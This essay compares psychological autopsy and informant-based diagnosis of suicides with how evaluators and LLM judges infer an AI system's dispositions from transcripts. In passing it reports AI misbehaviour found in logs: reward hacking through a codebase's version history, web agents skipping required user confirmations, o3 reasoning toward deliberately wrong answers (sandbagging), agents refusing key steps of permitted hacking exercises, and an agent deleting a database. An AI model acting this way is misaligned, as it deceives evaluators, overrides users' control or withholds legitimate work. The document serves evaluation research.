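# Inferring an AI system's dispositions from its logs: lessons from psychological autopsy and retrospective diagnosis

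## Two ways of judging a subject that cannot be examined

A psychological autopsy reconstructs a dead person's mental state from records and interviews with people who knew them. Coroners order one when they cannot tell whether a death was a suicide or an accident, and researchers carry them out in large numbers to learn which mental disorders are common among people who kill themselves. The method is closely related to retrospective diagnosis, in which a clinician diagnoses someone, often a historical figure, after the fact and without examining them.

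People who evaluate AI models now have a similar task. An evaluator reads the log of a model's work, or has another model read it, and infers what the first model is disposed to do. Clinicians have been making this kind of inference for more than sixty years, much longer than evaluators have been reading AI logs, and have a literature on how it goes wrong.

### The coroner's unclear deaths

A death has a cause and a mode. The cause is physical, such as asphyxiation. The mode is how the death came about, and American practice recognises four: natural, accident, suicide and homicide. In *The Psychological Autopsy*, Shneidman gives the example of a person who drowns in a swimming pool. The cause is drowning, but the swimmer may have got into difficulty, gone in meaning to die, or been held under by someone else. Shneidman calls deaths whose mode is unclear "equivocal" and estimates that they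 make up between 5 and 20 percent of all deaths that need certifying.

Theodore Curphey, the chief medical examiner-coroner of Los Angeles County, faced this problem in the late 1950s with a number of drug deaths. A toxicology report gives the amount of a drug in the blood, but not the dead person's usual dose, their tolerance, or what they expected the drug to do. Around 1958 Curphey invited Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow, who directed the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, to study the cases with him. The psychiatrist Robert Litman also worked on them, and Shneidman coined the term "psychological autopsy". Botello, Noguchi and colleagues (2011), two of whom ran the coroner's office, date the first psychological autopsy to 1960 in *Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy Over 50 Years*. They add that the method arose partly because the office had no investigators of its own and depended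 on police reports, which were often poor.

The investigators interviewed people who had known the dead. Shneidman would telephone the family, then visit the house and ask what the person had been like. Sometimes a relative would bring out letters or a diary, and one widow showed him a suicide note she had hidden from the police. After Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, Curphey appointed a panel of experts who, with a large staff, interviewed her relatives, friends, business associates and psychiatrist under a promise of confidentiality. The psychological finding was only one part of the evidence in a case. At what the Los Angeles office calls its Mode Conference, an investigator describes the scene, a pathologist and a toxicologist report, the mental health expert presents the psychological autopsy, and the coroner decides.

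The method then developed in two directions. One was its use in court, where the question is always about a single death. Canter (2000), in *Psychological autopsies*, lists life insurance policies that are void if the holder committed suicide, compensation claims over a suicide that followed an injury at work, and contested wills. In the dispute over Howard Hughes's estate, a psychologist made a retrospective diagnosis, concluding that mental problems, head injuries and drug misuse had turned a once vigorous man into a recluse. Courts sometimes need to know more than whether a death was suicide or an accident. Scott, Swartz and Warburton (2006), in *The Psychological Autopsy*, recount the case of George Terry, who took arsenic while holding a policy that excluded death by his own hand. The US Supreme Court held that the insurer still had to pay if Terry's reason was so impaired that he could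 not understand the nature and consequences of the act. In jurisdictions that follow this rule, an expert has to judge how disturbed the dead person was as well as what they intended.

The other way led to research on many deaths at once, and the Los Angeles group is not the only one credited with inventing it. Washington University's *The Question of Suicide* credits two of its own psychiatrists, Eli Robins and George Murphy, who studied 134 suicides in and around St. Louis between May 1956 and May 1957. They waited at least six weeks after each death and then put a few hundred set questions to relatives, physicians, landladies and co-workers, often for more than two hours. In the evenings they met and diagnosed the dead using a new set of criteria. They concluded that at least 90 percent had had some psychiatric illness. An encyclopedia entry, *Autopsy, Psychological*, traces the method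 to an earlier study by Gregory Zilboorg of 93 suicides by New York police officers between 1934 and 1940. Shneidman gets credit for the name and the coroner's procedure, but the structured interview that ends in a diagnosis looks more like the St. Louis design. A study in Seville that ran from 2006 to 2016, *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales*, is typical of the later form. Psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed relatives, usually 3 to 18 months after the death, and agreed on a diagnosis in a meeting.

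A coroner does not know the mode of death, whereas Robins and Murphy knew from the start that all 134 people they studied had killed themselves, and were looking for the illness. One widow's mistaken account can lead a coroner to the wrong verdict but may have little effect on the findings of a large study. If most relatives make a mistake in the same direction, however, the study's findings will be biased, and interviewing more relatives will not correct them.

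### What a transcript contains, and who reads it

Most of the AI systems in question are agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes something, a tool runs, the result comes back, and the model writes again. The transcript is the stored log of such a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the transcript into three layers.

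- The inputs are everything the model had before it acted: the task, its constraints, the list of tools, any standing instructions.
- The execution is the loop itself, from a handful of steps to thousands. It holds the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, and often its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers.
- The outputs are the final submission and its grade, ideally with the rubric that the grader used.

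An evaluator may need only the execution to judge what a model can do. To call something reward hacking (earning the score by a route the task's designers did not intend), the evaluator also needs the instructions, since a model that rewrites a test file may be cheating or may be doing what someone asked. The inputs are surprisingly hard to recover because the test, the surrounding software and the model's provider each supply a part. Small details in the log can also matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from this that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later.

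People read the logs first, but they cannot read everything. Dubois and colleagues describe hacking exercises on which models did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They then searched all the assistant's messages for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to see how common this was. The search caught a few cases but missed others because models word their refusals in many ways, and newer models refuse differently from older ones.

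Researchers therefore use LLM judges, which are language models that read transcripts and grade them. Judges can recognize paraphrases that a word search would miss, and they can grade thousands of logs. Dubois and colleagues find them promising for detecting explicit signs of reward hacking, but less so for subtle ones, and advise that people check the results. Tools for this kind of grading are becoming more common. *Transect* (2026) describes software that converts the logs of long runs, including work that a main agent delegated to sub-agents, into one format so that the same automated scans can cover all of it. The user chooses which models act as judges and how many times to repeat each call.

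Log analysis usually produces a label for the behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples from several testing organisations: reward hacking by agents that looked up the future state of a codebase in its version history, policy breaches by web agents that skipped a required user confirmation, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The evidence for sandbagging was a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that ended "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another run, o3 considered underperforming and then gave an honest answer. Only the log distinguishes that run from one by a model that never considered underperforming, because the final answer is the same.

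Like coroners and psychiatrists, log readers deal with both single cases and populations. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an agent has deleted a database, a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety analysis, and the reader's main worry is missing one. But a claim about how often a model misbehaves requires a reader whose errors are not all in the same direction.

### Act, capability, disposition

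When a shopper gets ten pounds too much in change and walks out with it, that is an act. Returning the money was within her capability, since she can count and could have gone back to the till. Whether she is dishonest about money depends on her disposition, meaning what she would tend to do across a range of conditions, including with small and large sums, with the cashier watching or looking away, and on occasions that nobody ever observes. This one act doesn't establish her disposition, because she may keep money whenever she can, or she may have been late for a bus and not looked at her change.

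AI evaluators make the same division in slightly different words. Dubois and colleagues separate capabilities ("Can the agent solve complex tasks?") from propensities ("Does it refuse harmful requests?") and from behaviour, such as being too wordy. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) use the detective's categories of means, motive and opportunity in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They treat capability tests as evidence of means. For motive, they want logs of observed misbehaviour, incidents of reward hacking, and "honeypot" tests, which tempt the model to misbehave. Misalignment is a disposition to act against what a model's developers or users intend, and no one can observe it directly in a transcript the way they can observe that the model deleted a file.

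Some evaluators don't let their judges infer dispositions. In *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents differ on everyday tasks, the LLM judge must give each transcript exactly one label and point to the passage that decided it. It may not guess what the assistant would have done with more turns, so each label describes only an act. The researchers then have to infer any disposition from the labels themselves, and do so openly, instead of leaving it to the judge.

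A coroner's team tends to reason in the opposite direction, using a dead person's habits to interpret one act that nobody saw. Shneidman's outline for an investigation covers the person's personality, lifestyle and usual reactions to stress. An AI evaluator has a full record of what the system did but knows little about its habits.

### Counterparts

Most parts of a psychological autopsy have a rough equivalent in the evaluation of a model.

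| Psychological autopsy | Transcript evaluation | Where the likeness is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and friends | LLM judges | Relatives knew the person for years and rely on memory; a judge knows only the text and can reread it |
| Diaries and letters | Chain of thought | People keep diaries apart from what they do; a model writes its reasoning in the course of the task |
| Medical records | Earlier evaluations | The records concern the same person; the evaluations may concern an earlier version of the model |
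| Psychiatric diagnosis | A label such as "deceptive" | Psychiatrists share published criteria; evaluators often write their own rubric |

Canter found that psychological autopsies still had no agreed standard procedure after about forty years of use, and Dubois and colleagues report that log analysis has none either.

Reading an AI system's logs differs from psychological autopsy in two major ways, and the first is the record. Most of the evidence in a psychological autopsy is what Zhang, Wang and Fang (2018), in *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*, call proxy data, meaning statements about the subject by someone else. A transcript records the model's output verbatim, and only the readings of it are secondhand. If a judge reports that a model lied in step 40, anyone with the log can check that step, whereas nobody can look up what a man said at breakfast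 the week before he died. In the FBI's equivocal death analysis, agents interview no one and work from the crime scene and the police file. Canter thinks this procedure is open to many more distortions than a full psychological autopsy. An evaluator with a transcript also works from a file, but a far better one, though it records only outputs and some logs lack the reasoning text.

The other difference is that a model can usually be run again. In the hacking exercises that Dubois and colleagues describe, the agents attempted each of 40 challenges ten times. An evaluator can also restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript with one detail changed, which is called replay or resampling. Suicide researchers cannot repeat a case, so they can only look for patterns across people. Rerunning a model may also be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it or the evaluator cannot reconstruct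 its exact input.

The closest thing to an earlier comparison is *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, by the psychiatrist Fukui (2026). It discusses a technical report on Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in April 2026. The report included an outside psychiatrist's findings from about twenty hours of sessions with the model. Fukui objects that clinicians trust patients' accounts of themselves only because they can check them against the patients' histories, their relatives and colleagues, and their conduct over time. None of this was available in the sessions with the model, and Fukui writes, "There is no collateral informant." This seems right as a criticism of the interviews, but it has less force against evaluation as a whole. Fukui points to a finding elsewhere in the report by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, that the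 model's statements about which harmless tasks it preferred only weakly predicted which ones it chose. Eleos had therefore checked the model's statements against its conduct, which is much of what clinicians want informants for.

Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, also connect AI with the psychological autopsy, but in their case the AI does the examining. They discuss software that searches a dead person's messages and browsing history for signs of depression. No published work seems to compare the psychological autopsy with the reading of a model's transcripts, so the comparison here has not yet been criticized.

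## How a psychological autopsy reaches a diagnosis

A research autopsy follows a fairly fixed series of steps. Researchers identify the deaths from a coroner's register. Interviewers question relatives and friends, read whatever records they can get, and write a short case history of the person's life. A panel then agrees on which disorder the person had, if any. Two Canadian projects have published their procedures in enough detail to follow. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* (Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues, 2013) covers all 120 suicides by Inuit in that Arctic territory between 2003 and 2006. *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide* (Notredame, Chawky and colleagues, 2020) draws on 303 suicides in Quebec and New Brunswick.

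### From the coroner's register to the informant

In both projects, the coroner had already ruled each death a suicide. The Nunavut coroner did so after a physical autopsy and a review of medical records and police information. The researchers accepted these rulings, so any suicide recorded as an accident would be missing from the sample.

Some deaths on the register are also left out of the study. Notredame and colleagues included about 75 percent of theirs and excluded the rest because of legal obstacles, because there was no informant, or because the dead person had no contact with the family. People without an informant had probably been more isolated than the others, so excluding them could bias an estimate of how isolated people were before they died.

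A parent or partner is usually the best informant on someone's childhood and general history. Chachamovich and colleagues add that a sibling or friend may know about drug use or quarrels that a young person's parents never heard of, and they recommend interviewing more than one informant, separately where possible. Their team carried out 279 interviews about the 120 dead, an average of 2.3 for each. Friends (66) and mothers (57) were the most common informants, followed by siblings and partners, and four were teachers or school counsellors. The interviewer decided how many people to see based on how much the earlier interviews had yielded. The Quebec team preferred to interview parents, then siblings, then current or former spouses, then adult children, and in some cases it interviewed two people. *Autopsie psychologique*, from Inserm, the French national institute for medical research, recommends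 that a study state what it counts as a "good" informant and how many it requires.

Researchers schedule interviews to balance the informants' grief against the fading of their memories. The Quebec interviews took place 6 to 18 months after the death. In Nunavut the team waited at least a year to avoid the first period of mourning, and because the fieldwork went on until 2010, the average gap was 39.6 months. Many of these informants therefore had to describe how someone had slept, eaten and behaved more than three years earlier.

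### The interview, the records and the panel

The diagnosis comes mostly from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-IV (SCID), which takes the interviewer through the criteria in the fourth edition of the American psychiatric manual, disorder by disorder. One part covers Axis I, which includes depression, schizophrenia, anxiety disorders and addiction. The other covers the personality disorders, on Axis II. Clinicians designed the SCID for patients, but in a psychological autopsy the informant answers it on the dead person's behalf.

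For a diagnosis of major depression, for example, DSM-IV requires at least five of nine symptoms in the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. A mother can often say whether her son had stopped eating or was awake at four in the morning. If the interviewer asks whether he felt worthless, she can repeat something he told her or guess from how he behaved, but the SCID has no separate score for a guess.

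Besides using the SCID, interviewers ask open questions about the person's life and use other scales, including ones for impulsiveness and aggression. In Nunavut, an interview typically took about two hours, and informants who wanted to speak Inuktitut could choose their own interpreter. They readily described psychiatric symptoms, though they sometimes explained them in cultural rather than clinical terms. In Quebec, the investigators saw each informant two or three times, usually for two to three hours. They drew a timeline, asked the informant to mark well-remembered events on it, and used those to date the others. Interviewers using a form from the Indian Health Service, a US government agency, do not read the questions out verbatim, and the form has a space for noting anything in the respondent's manner that bears on the validity of the answers.

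The researchers then turn to documents. The Nunavut team read medical and prison charts. The Quebec team obtained hospital files through the coroner's office, with the family's signed agreement, and used diaries and appointment books where these existed. Records can show a hospital stay that an informant has forgotten, but they exist only for people who sought treatment or came to an institution's attention.

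After the interviews and chart review, the Nunavut interviewer decided whether the person had met the criteria for each disorder and wrote a narrative of the person's life, covering upbringing, school, work, romantic relationships and any psychiatric symptoms. The interviewer sent the narrative to a coordinating centre with the completed questionnaires and a copy of the records. Other teams leave the decision to a panel. In *Comparing Childhood Characteristics of Adopted and Non-adopted Individuals Deceased by Suicide*, a group of researchers, psychiatrists, psychologists and other practitioners discussed a short case summary, or vignette, until they agreed on a diagnosis. Notredame and colleagues used expert raters for a different judgment, how much adversity each person had faced in every five-year period of life, and had them score each case independently before discussing it. Scoring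 independently leaves a record of how much the experts disagreed. Panel members who work from a vignette still depend on what its writer chose to include.

Many studies also need a comparison group, and teams diagnose its members in different ways, which affects the results. The Nunavut researchers picked 120 living people matched to the suicides by age, sex and community. They asked these controls for consent but interviewed only their relatives and friends, so that the diagnoses in both groups came from the same kind of evidence. Even so, they held fewer interviews for each control (1.8) than for each suicide. In *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis*, by contrast, researchers diagnosed the suicides through informants and interviewed the controls in person. If relatives tend to report more or less depression than people report in themselves, this design will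 produce a difference between suicides and controls even where none exists.

### Checking informants against the living

Researchers have tested the method mostly on living people, because the dead cannot be asked whether their relatives described them correctly. They usually report the result as kappa, a measure of agreement between two sources that corrects for chance. If p is the proportion of cases on which the two sources agree, and c is the proportion expected by chance, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

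Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when a disorder is uncommon. Suppose two interviewers each diagnose 10 people out of 100, but only 2 people receive the diagnosis from both. The interviewers also agree that 82 people don't have the disorder, so their raw agreement is 84 percent. Chance alone would produce 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.11.

The simplest test is whether different clinicians reach the same diagnosis. *Concordance of DSM-IV Axis I and II diagnoses* (Schneider, Maurer and colleagues, 2004) checked this for the SCID with 33 people, and repeated the interview with 29 to see whether the results were stable. In both tests, kappa was above 0.84 for mood disorders, substance-related disorders, and anxiety and adjustment disorders, and above 0.65 for personality disorders. In *Validity of Best-estimate Methodology in Assessing Psychosocial Risk Factors* (Chan,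 Pang and Chiu, 2007), two psychiatrists in Hong Kong independently interviewed the same 20 psychiatric inpatients before the main study began, and their kappa was 0.93.

A harder test compares what informants say about a living person with what that person says, as Schneider and colleagues did for 35 people. Kappa was above 0.79 for most Axis I disorders and above 0.65 for most personality disorders. When they compared scores for individual personality disorders instead of yes-or-no diagnoses, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.72. They caution that few of the 35 had any psychiatric disorder, and with so few cases a single disagreement can change kappa a lot. For example, if four of the 35 had depression, and informants correctly identified three of them and wrongly identified nobody, kappa would be 0.84. One more missed case would lower it to 0.64.

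Other studies of this kind had similar results. Chachamovich and colleagues cite Zhang's research group, which found good reliability in a Chinese sample of suicides and living controls. *Concordance of psychiatric symptom ratings* came out of laboratory research on post-mortem brains, in which scientists need to know what illness the person had. The researchers asked 20 people and their next of kin the same questions. Positive agreement, which excludes cases where both sources report no disorder, was 0.97 for major depression and 0.81 for bipolar disorder.

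Healthy volunteers are a poor stand-in for people who killed themselves, however, and their relatives have no death to grieve or explain. People who survive a suicide attempt are a closer match. Conner and colleagues (2001), in *The validity of proxy-based data in suicide research*, studied 80 patients aged 50 or over who were in hospital after an attempt. They found substantial agreement between patient and informant for major depression, bipolar disorder and substance dependence, and moderate agreement for anxiety disorders and for psychoses other than the mood disorders. Agreement was poor for substance abuse, the milder of the two DSM-IV diagnoses for alcohol and drug problems. The researchers based one set of diagnoses on interviews with patients and the other on interviews with informants, but used the patient's earlier medical and psychiatric records for both. This resembles what an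 autopsy team does, but the shared records raised agreement above what the interviews alone would have produced.

Chan and colleagues studied 71 adults in Hong Kong who had attempted suicide, each of whom nominated an informant who knew them well. One psychiatrist interviewed the patient and read the medical file, while another interviewed only the informant and saw no file. The researchers treated the first psychiatrist's diagnosis as correct and compared the informant-based diagnosis with it. For most disorders, they report that informant-based diagnoses had high sensitivity (the share of people with the disorder who were correctly identified) and high specificity (the share of people without it who were correctly cleared).

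Both exceptions concerned depression. Sensitivity for major depression at any time in the patient's life was 0.75, so informants missed a quarter of the people who had been depressed. Specificity for current depression, including its milder chronic form, was 0.79, so about one in five patients who did not qualify for the diagnosis by their own account did qualify by the informant's. If 40 people in a sample of 100 were depressed, informants with that specificity would report about 53 as depressed, even if they caught every true case.

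Conditions were also unusually good for the informants. Nearly three-quarters of them lived with the patient, and 85 percent said they had seen the patient the day before the attempt. They were interviewed 7.7 weeks after the attempt on average, while an autopsy interview may come a year or more after the death. In an autopsy, the informant is also often the legal next of kin or whoever is available, rather than the person the subject would have chosen. Chan and colleagues note most of this. They also failed to recruit 37 of the 108 eligible patients, and 22 of those 37 had no psychiatric diagnosis. The study therefore disproportionately lacked the patients needed to test whether informants see illness where there is none.

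Only one of these designs uses people who have died. In it, Kelly and Mann compared autopsy diagnoses with those that clinicians had made while the person was alive. Chachamovich and colleagues report that the study had a sample of 131 and found kappas of 0.84 for Axis I disorders and 0.65 for personality disorders. The comparison is possible only for people who had seen a clinician, which leaves out the cases where an autopsy has the least evidence. And an autopsy team that has read the clinician's notes may agree with the clinician because of them.

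### What informants report worst

Informants report most reliably on things that happen in public. In the Hong Kong study, they agreed well with patients about divorce, bankruptcy, unemployment, bereavement and serious illness. They also knew whether there had been a suicide note. Agreement was only fair to moderate on how the patient had prepared, whether they had timed the attempt to avoid interruption, and what precautions they had taken against rescue. Agreement was low on conflict within the family or with friends and on a spouse's infidelity, perhaps because some informants were involved in the conflict.

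Conner, Conwell and Duberstein reached a similar result in the second paper on their hospital patients. They concluded that informants were reliable about suicidal behaviour, but about only some aspects of social support and stressful life events. Notredame and colleagues cite kappas from 0.38 to 0.70 for the life events, which is why they used timelines and family photographs.

Inner states are even harder for informants to report. Of the Hong Kong patients, 83 percent described their general health before the attempt as average to good, while 90 percent of informants described the patients' health that way. Informants named the patients' physical illnesses correctly but tended to overrate how well the patients felt. In 2018, almost sixty years after the first psychological autopsies, Niu, Jia and colleagues wrote in *The validity of proxy-based data on loneliness in suicide research* that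 no one had properly established whether informants' reports of loneliness were valid.

The results for personality disorders conflict. *Concordance between patients and informants* compared 105 psychiatric outpatients with people who knew them well, using an interview designed for these disorders. The median kappa was −0.01, so patient and informant agreed no more often than they would by chance. With graded scores instead of diagnoses, the median rose to 0.36. Both figures are well below the 0.65 of Schneider and colleagues. The two studies used different interviews, but the difference in subjects may matter more. In a mostly healthy group, informant and subject can agree that nothing is wrong, but outpatients often have some symptoms of a personality disorder, and the two sources agree on a diagnosis only if they place those symptoms on the same side of a threshold. The outpatient result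 deserves more weight for suicide research because the people in autopsy studies are much more like patients than like healthy volunteers. Investigators diagnosed a personality disorder in 145 of the 303 people in the Quebec and New Brunswick sample.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Reliability is necessary for validity, because two clinicians who give the same man different diagnoses can't both be right, but it isn't enough. If a widow tells an interviewer that her husband hardly drank, and the interviewer writes this in the vignette, every member of the panel may rule out alcoholism. Their kappa would be 1, but they would all be wrong if he had hidden a drinking problem from her. The figure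 of 0.93 from Hong Kong therefore means that two trained psychiatrists apply the criteria in the same way. It doesn't show whether an informant's account is true. Likewise, if two LLM judges give a transcript the same label, this shows only that they interpret it the same way.

Comparing informants with the subjects themselves comes closer to testing validity, because the two sources are different people, but it assumes that the subjects' own reports are correct. Chan and colleagues doubt this for their finding on current depression. Informants may have reported too much depression because they wanted a reason for the suicide attempt, or patients may have reported too little, since they think many Chinese patients describe distress as bodily complaints. Either error would produce the same specificity of 0.79. Among the outpatients with possible personality disorders, patients reported more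 symptoms overall than informants did, but informants also mentioned many symptoms that patients had left out, so neither list seems complete enough to be the standard for judging the other.

Psychiatry has no laboratory test that could settle a disputed diagnosis. Brugha and co-authors, who compared methods of diagnosing people in general population surveys, note that most psychiatric diagnoses have no satisfactory external validation, such as a detectable change in the body. They conclude that the best available standard is systematic observation of the symptoms by a clinically trained interviewer. That standard is sensible for surveys of living people, but a clinician conducting an autopsy cannot observe the person's symptoms. Researchers therefore compare a substitute, the informant interview, with a standard that is itself a convention.

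### The proposal to abandon the diagnosis

In 2012 the suicide researcher Heidi Hjelmeland and four colleagues argued that psychologists should stop using the autopsy to diagnose people. They disputed the belief that about 90 percent of those who kill themselves have a mental disorder, a figure usually attributed to *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (Cavanagh, Carson and colleagues, 2003). Much of the evidence for it comes from autopsies in which researchers interviewed a few relatives or friends, often years after the death. Hjelmeland's group examined the questions that lead to a diagnosis and concluded that relatives and friends cannot answer most of them reliably. A diagnosis based on unreliable answers cannot be valid, even if the clinician applies the criteria carefully and colleagues agree. The group wanted researchers instead to collect narratives from more people around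 each suicide, and to use them to understand what the person intended and in what circumstances.

The argument has two steps, one about the questions and one about the diagnosis. The first is right for some symptoms but overstated for others. Under DSM-IV, other people's observations can count as evidence of low mood, loss of interest and poor concentration, and they are required for agitation or slowed movement. DSM-IV has no such provision for feelings of worthlessness or guilt. The number of questions an informant can answer therefore depends on the disorder. Someone who lived with a heavy drinker saw much of the evidence for dependence, while someone whose brother heard voices may have known about them only if he mentioned them.

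Unreliable answers can still produce a reliable diagnosis. A diagnosis of depression requires only five of nine symptoms, so if a man had seven, an informant could miss two and still lead the clinician to the right conclusion. Similarly, patients and informants in the Hong Kong study agreed only modestly on many individual items of a scale of suicidal intent, but their agreement on the total score was 0.75. By the same reasoning, informants should do worst with mild disorders, where a person meets the criteria by a single symptom. Conner and colleagues found poor agreement for substance abuse but substantial agreement for dependence, which fits this well enough, though it is one result from 80 patients.

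Researchers who want to keep the diagnosis rely mainly on the validation studies. Chachamovich and colleagues, writing the year after Hjelmeland's paper, think these studies have shown that the method is reliable and valid. They add that some of the studies used interviews alone, and they expect better results when researchers also have medical charts. That expectation is reasonable for people who have charts. In *The next generation of psychological autopsy studies*, Conner and colleagues treat the method's weaknesses as problems of interview design. They recommend better questions about mental disorders and life events and more attention to personality and physical illness, and they weigh the benefits and difficulties of using the same protocol across studies. Such improvements might well reduce errors caused by vague questions or confused dates, but they cannot supply information that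 the informant never had.

Some later reviewers partly agree with the critics. *Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024) examined 22 papers on the method's limitations and still listed validity, reliability and the lack of standardisation among them. It favours keeping the method, mostly for the personal narratives, which is close to what Hjelmeland's group wanted to keep. Kaya and colleagues conclude that a psychological autopsy should not be used on its own to make a diagnosis, and that its value is in organising scattered evidence alongside other kinds of evidence.

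The validation studies are evidence that proxies can support some diagnoses. When informants live with someone and a trained interviewer questions them within a couple of months, their answers usually lead to the same diagnosis of major depression, bipolar disorder or substance dependence as the person's own. This is probably enough for research that compares groups, provided the researchers assess suicides and controls in the same way. The studies give much less support for diagnosing anxiety, milder drink and drug problems, and personality disorders, where the outpatient study gives reason to distrust a diagnosis from an informant altogether.

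They also leave open what it means when an autopsy finds no disorder. Joiner, Buchman-Schmitt and Chu list three possibilities in *Do undiagnosed suicide decedents have symptoms of a mental disorder?*: the person had no disorder, had one that the autopsy missed, or had symptoms that fell short of the threshold. A researcher who assumes that the autopsy missed something can explain away every negative result. Choosing between these possibilities would require knowing how often informants miss a disorder, and how often they report one that was not there, in actual autopsies and not only among survivors who picked their own informants. Nobody has measured either rate for a case like that of a man who lived alone and never saw a doctor, and whose brother answers the SCID three years after the death.

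## What informants get wrong, and whether AI judges err in the same way

A man who wrongly tells an interviewer that his dead brother was never depressed may have missed the signs or forgotten them, or he may need to remember his brother as cheerful. These errors have different causes, so a language model that reads a log could be prone to one and not another.

### What an informant is in a position to see

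Other people can judge some personality traits more easily than others. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, asked 165 people to rate themselves and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. The study tested Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts that people know themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, and that others know them better on traits that people badly want to have or not to have, such as intelligence.

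In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. Close friends and relatives rated nearly everyone too high, but they still gave higher ratings to more intelligent and attractive people. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, attributes the errors in self-ratings to strong motives, which distort how people see themselves, and not always in a flattering direction.

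This mostly counts against the psychological autopsy, since its interviewers ask a great deal about mental and emotional life, where Vazire would trust the person over the friend. But it also casts some doubt on studies that check an informant's account against a living patient's. Drinking is visible to others and embarrassing to admit, so when a patient and his wife disagree about it, the wife may well be right. Patients' errors could explain some of the poor agreement that Conner and colleagues found on substance abuse.

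Informants also see different parts of a person's life. In 1987 Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell pooled 119 studies of children's emotional and behavioural problems. Two people in the same role, such as two parents, agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.60. The average was only 0.28 for people in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.22 between children and the people describing them. Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues pooled 341 later studies in 2015 and again found an average of 0.28. Agreement about adults is not much higher. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*, a summary from the publisher of Achenbach's questionnaires, gives an average correlation of 0.30 between adults' reports on themselves and informants' reports on them when the two used different questionnaires.

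A correlation of 0.28 means that one report accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the other. Not all of the rest is error, as De Los Reyes has argued for years. A boy may fight at school and be quiet at home, so his teacher and his mother can disagree and both be right. Neither has seen enough to judge his disposition as a whole. An LLM judge has the same limitation, because it has only the runs it is given. A second judge reading the same log will probably agree with the first, just as the boy's parents would probably agree with each other, but neither judge has evidence of how the system behaves in other settings.

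### Explaining a tragedy

In 1958 the psychologist D. H. Stott reported that mothers of children with Down syndrome remembered more emotional shocks during pregnancy than other mothers did, and suggested that the shocks had helped to cause the condition. A year later Jérôme Lejeune and colleagues showed that people with Down syndrome have an extra chromosome. It is nearly always present from conception, so shocks during pregnancy cannot be the cause. The mothers may still have been describing real events. They had more reason than mothers of healthy children to go over the pregnancy repeatedly, looking for an explanation, and so could remember more. Researchers who study life events call this search for an explanation "effort after meaning".

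Relatives of people who killed themselves have at least as much to explain. If a man lost his job a month before he died, his family will remember it and will probably mention it early in the interview, while the family of a living man in the comparison group may not think of his job loss at all. Interviewing relatives in both groups, as the Nunavut team did, does not solve this problem, because only the bereaved relatives are looking for a cause.

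The effects of grief and guilt are harder to predict because they can bias an account in either direction. A father who thinks he should have noticed something may insist that there was nothing to notice, or that his daughter was so ill that nobody could have saved her. Psychologists have also long suspected that depression leads mothers to over-report their children's problems. John Richters reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found that it did not establish this, because the children of depressed mothers may really have more problems, and few researchers had assessed the children independently. Suicide researchers have the same difficulty with bereaved informants, and they can no longer assess the person who died.

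Zhang and colleagues studied 416 living people in rural China and gave their informants a depression questionnaire. The scores were low, but these informants had not lost the person they were describing, and the researchers name grief as one reason their results might not hold for suicides. The researchers also compared these informants with those for 392 suicides from the same project. The main informants for the suicides were older (a median age of 49, against 36), had less schooling and knew the subject less well. The suicides and the living subjects therefore had different kinds of informants, apart from any difference in grief.

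### Combining two accounts

If one informant is unreliable, the researcher can ask a second, but then needs a rule for cases where the two disagree.

Suppose that each informant has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and that they make their errors independently. If a study accepts a diagnosis when either informant reports it, it misses a case only when both informants miss it. That has a probability of 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so sensitivity rises to 0.91. But specificity falls to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, because a healthy person is now classified correctly only if both informants report no diagnosis. If the study instead requires both informants to report the diagnosis, sensitivity falls to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. A healthy person is then misdiagnosed only when both informants are wrong, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so specificity rises to 0.99.

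Neither rule is better in general. If 100 of 1,000 people are ill, accepting either report identifies 91 of them but also labels 171 healthy people as ill. Requiring both identifies only 49 and mislabels 9 healthy people. Someone who wants a list of people to follow up might accept the 171 false alarms. Someone estimating how common the illness is would count 262 cases instead of 100 under the first rule, and 58 under the second.

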